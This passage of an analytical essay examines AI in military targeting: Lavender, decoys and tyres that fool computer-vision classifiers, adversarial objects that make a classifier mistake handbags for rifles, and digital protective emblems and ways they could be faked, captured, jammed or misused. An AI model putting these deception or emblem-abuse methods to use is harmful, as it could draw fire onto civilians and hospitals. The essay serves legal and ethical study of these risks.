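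Some critics think accuracy is the wrong test. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that faster targeting allows more strikes, so total harm can rise even if each strike becomes more precise. He notes that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets came from AI, or how many the army would have found without it. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found Lavender violated humanitarian law. Like other conclusions about Lavender, this one depends on accounts of a system that outsiders can't inspect.

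### Decoys and false signatures

Most imitation in war is meant to attract fire rather than prevent it. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden decoys of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A person looking at a picture of one would still see a plane, but Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise one.

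Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force seemed to have destroyed the Red Force's artillery, but it had fired at decoy guns and at the false signatures of units and troops. Firing revealed its own positions, and it lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander explained the trick afterwards, so this account of a staged success can't show how often decoys work in war.

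Chinese military writers recommend coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures, as well as its engine vibration. Faking all of these should cost more than faking one, unless a single product supplies several. Defense One lists a Chinese company that sells inflatable, full-size radar vehicles with moving parts, and others that sell signature simulators. One of the Chinese military's own drone regiments has practised telling real targets from false ones since 2023, and the military's official newspaper has warned commanders against depending too much on the technology.

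Decoys can endanger civilians when they confuse a classifier in a crowded place. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, describes a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty. He then imagines an army that causes an enemy weapon to classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, to draw fire away from its own soldiers. Countermeasures against AI are generally lawful, but Kwik argues that responsibility should pass to whoever made the countermeasure if they could foresee such harm. He adds that military classifiers are prone to mistakes because developers have few labelled pictures to train them on, since people photograph infantry fighting vehicles far less often than everyday subjects such as dogs.

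### Emblems that machines can read

A weapon that navigates by radar can't detect a painted cross. Hinck and colleagues, whose work the German defence ministry funded, propose an emblem that non-visual sensors could detect. A hospital would broadcast its position and a secure code by radar. An approaching weapon would look up the hospital in a database, send a radio query to a tag in the building, and abandon its attack if the tag returned the correct response. The first signal might arrive up to 30 seconds before a missile, which could also give some people time to get out.

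The emblem would carry a digital certificate, like those that websites use. The issuer, perhaps the ICRC, could revoke a certificate after misuse, or revoke all of one side's certificates. Revocation would punish misuse faster than a trial would, but revoking all of a side's certificates would also strip its honest hospitals of protection.

A valid certificate is hard to forge, but a side can misuse a genuine one by putting a command post in a certified hospital or by capturing an ambulance and using its tag. As with aircraft identification, a correct reply proves only that something with the key has answered. The reward for cheating would also be greater than with a painted emblem, because a digital emblem could stop an attack automatically. Even a pause while a human decides would give the cheating side time to shoot the weapon down. An enemy could also jam the beacon, making a real hospital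 look unmarked.

Mobile medics face a worse problem, because a long-range signal reveals their location to everyone. Hinck and colleagues therefore prefer short-range tags for ambulances. They also suggest putting a radio tag on every portable weapon and treating people without one as protected. A fighter could easily fake protected status by pulling off the tag.

Hinck and colleagues suggest using software that recognises posture to identify wounded and surrendering fighters, who can't be expected to carry a transmitter. They admit that fighters could learn which postures protect them from attack. But a man who lies still to look wounded can't fight while he does so. There is little risk in having a weapon hold fire and keep watching him, but troops who walk up to him may be killed.

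The ICRC's Authenticated Digital Emblem (ADEM) marks protected computers and networks, such as a hospital's servers. Its signed certificates let someone check that a recognised authority has vouched for a system. Kwik and Wiese report that it was recently tested at an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre, and they think defensive AI programs are extremely unlikely to fake it. It would stop a program from inventing an ICRC network. A dishonest government could still certify a military network as protected, though the signature would be evidence of who had lied. ADEM also helps criminals find hospitals to extort.

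### Treating doubt as civilian status

For people who show no emblem, the protocol instead requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Civilians don't have to own a device, register or reveal their position. A fighter can exploit the rule by taking off his uniform, though he commits perfidy if he then uses the disguise to kill.

The rule doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment. The US Defense Department revised its manual in 2023 to tell commanders to presume people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. An engineer has to turn such phrases into a number. If the required confidence were 95%, and only 90% of the people a system marked as fighters were fighters, its mark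 alone could not justify an attack.

| Remedy | Who could fake it | Cost of faking | Does it expose honest people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted emblem | Anyone | Paint, and the risk of punishment | To anyone in sight |
| Authenticated beacon or tag | A side with a valid certificate, or someone who captures one | Low for them, high for others; risk of revocation | Yes, over long distances for a beacon |
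| ADEM | A dishonest issuer, or a thief with the key | Low for the issuer, but it leaves signed evidence | Identifies protected computers to criminals |
| Posture recognition | Any fighter | Some practice, and not fighting meanwhile | No |
| Presumption of civilian status | Any fighter out of uniform | Almost nothing, and the risk of punishment | No |

None of these helps if the attacker ignores the answer. Hinck and colleagues cite the American airstrikes that destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people. The organisation had already given the military the hospital's coordinates.

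### Whether a machine can make the judgement

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Robots don't panic or want revenge, but his best argument is that they don't have to protect themselves. Suppose a soldier meets someone who may be about to kill him, and he values his own life and a civilian's equally. By the threshold rule, he should hold fire unless the person is more likely than not to be an attacker. If only a robot is at risk, and losing it is a hundredth as bad as killing a civilian, it should hold fire unless the chance that the person is an attacker exceeds 99%.

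But a remotely controlled drone has the same advantage, and a human can decide when it fires. The argument therefore supports keeping soldiers out of danger more clearly than letting machines choose targets. Officers told Abraham that Lavender's speed left less time for deliberation, although a machine could also be used to wait and watch.

The ICRC has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A strong objection to these weapons is that nobody can establish how often they would misidentify people in combat. A test on old pictures can't show how a classifier will perform once the enemy has studied it, and after a strike the people who could correct the record may be dead. A soldier's error rate is unknown too, but other soldiers don't all make his mistake at once, and a court can ask him what he saw. Opponents also often say that machines lack intuition and empathy,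 which Velenczei thinks makes them poor at handling unpredictable situations. This objection is weaker because humans also misread strangers, as they did in the Kunduz attack and many smaller incidents.

Machines are easiest to justify when they can only stop an attack. If a human has already approved a strike, a system that checks for a red cross, a valid certificate or raised hands can save protected people whom the human failed to recognize. A false emblem could still get soldiers killed, so the side using the system would need to investigate some of the attacks it stopped. A system that puts people on a target list is much harder to defend, because its mistakes can kill people whom nobody would otherwise have attacked.
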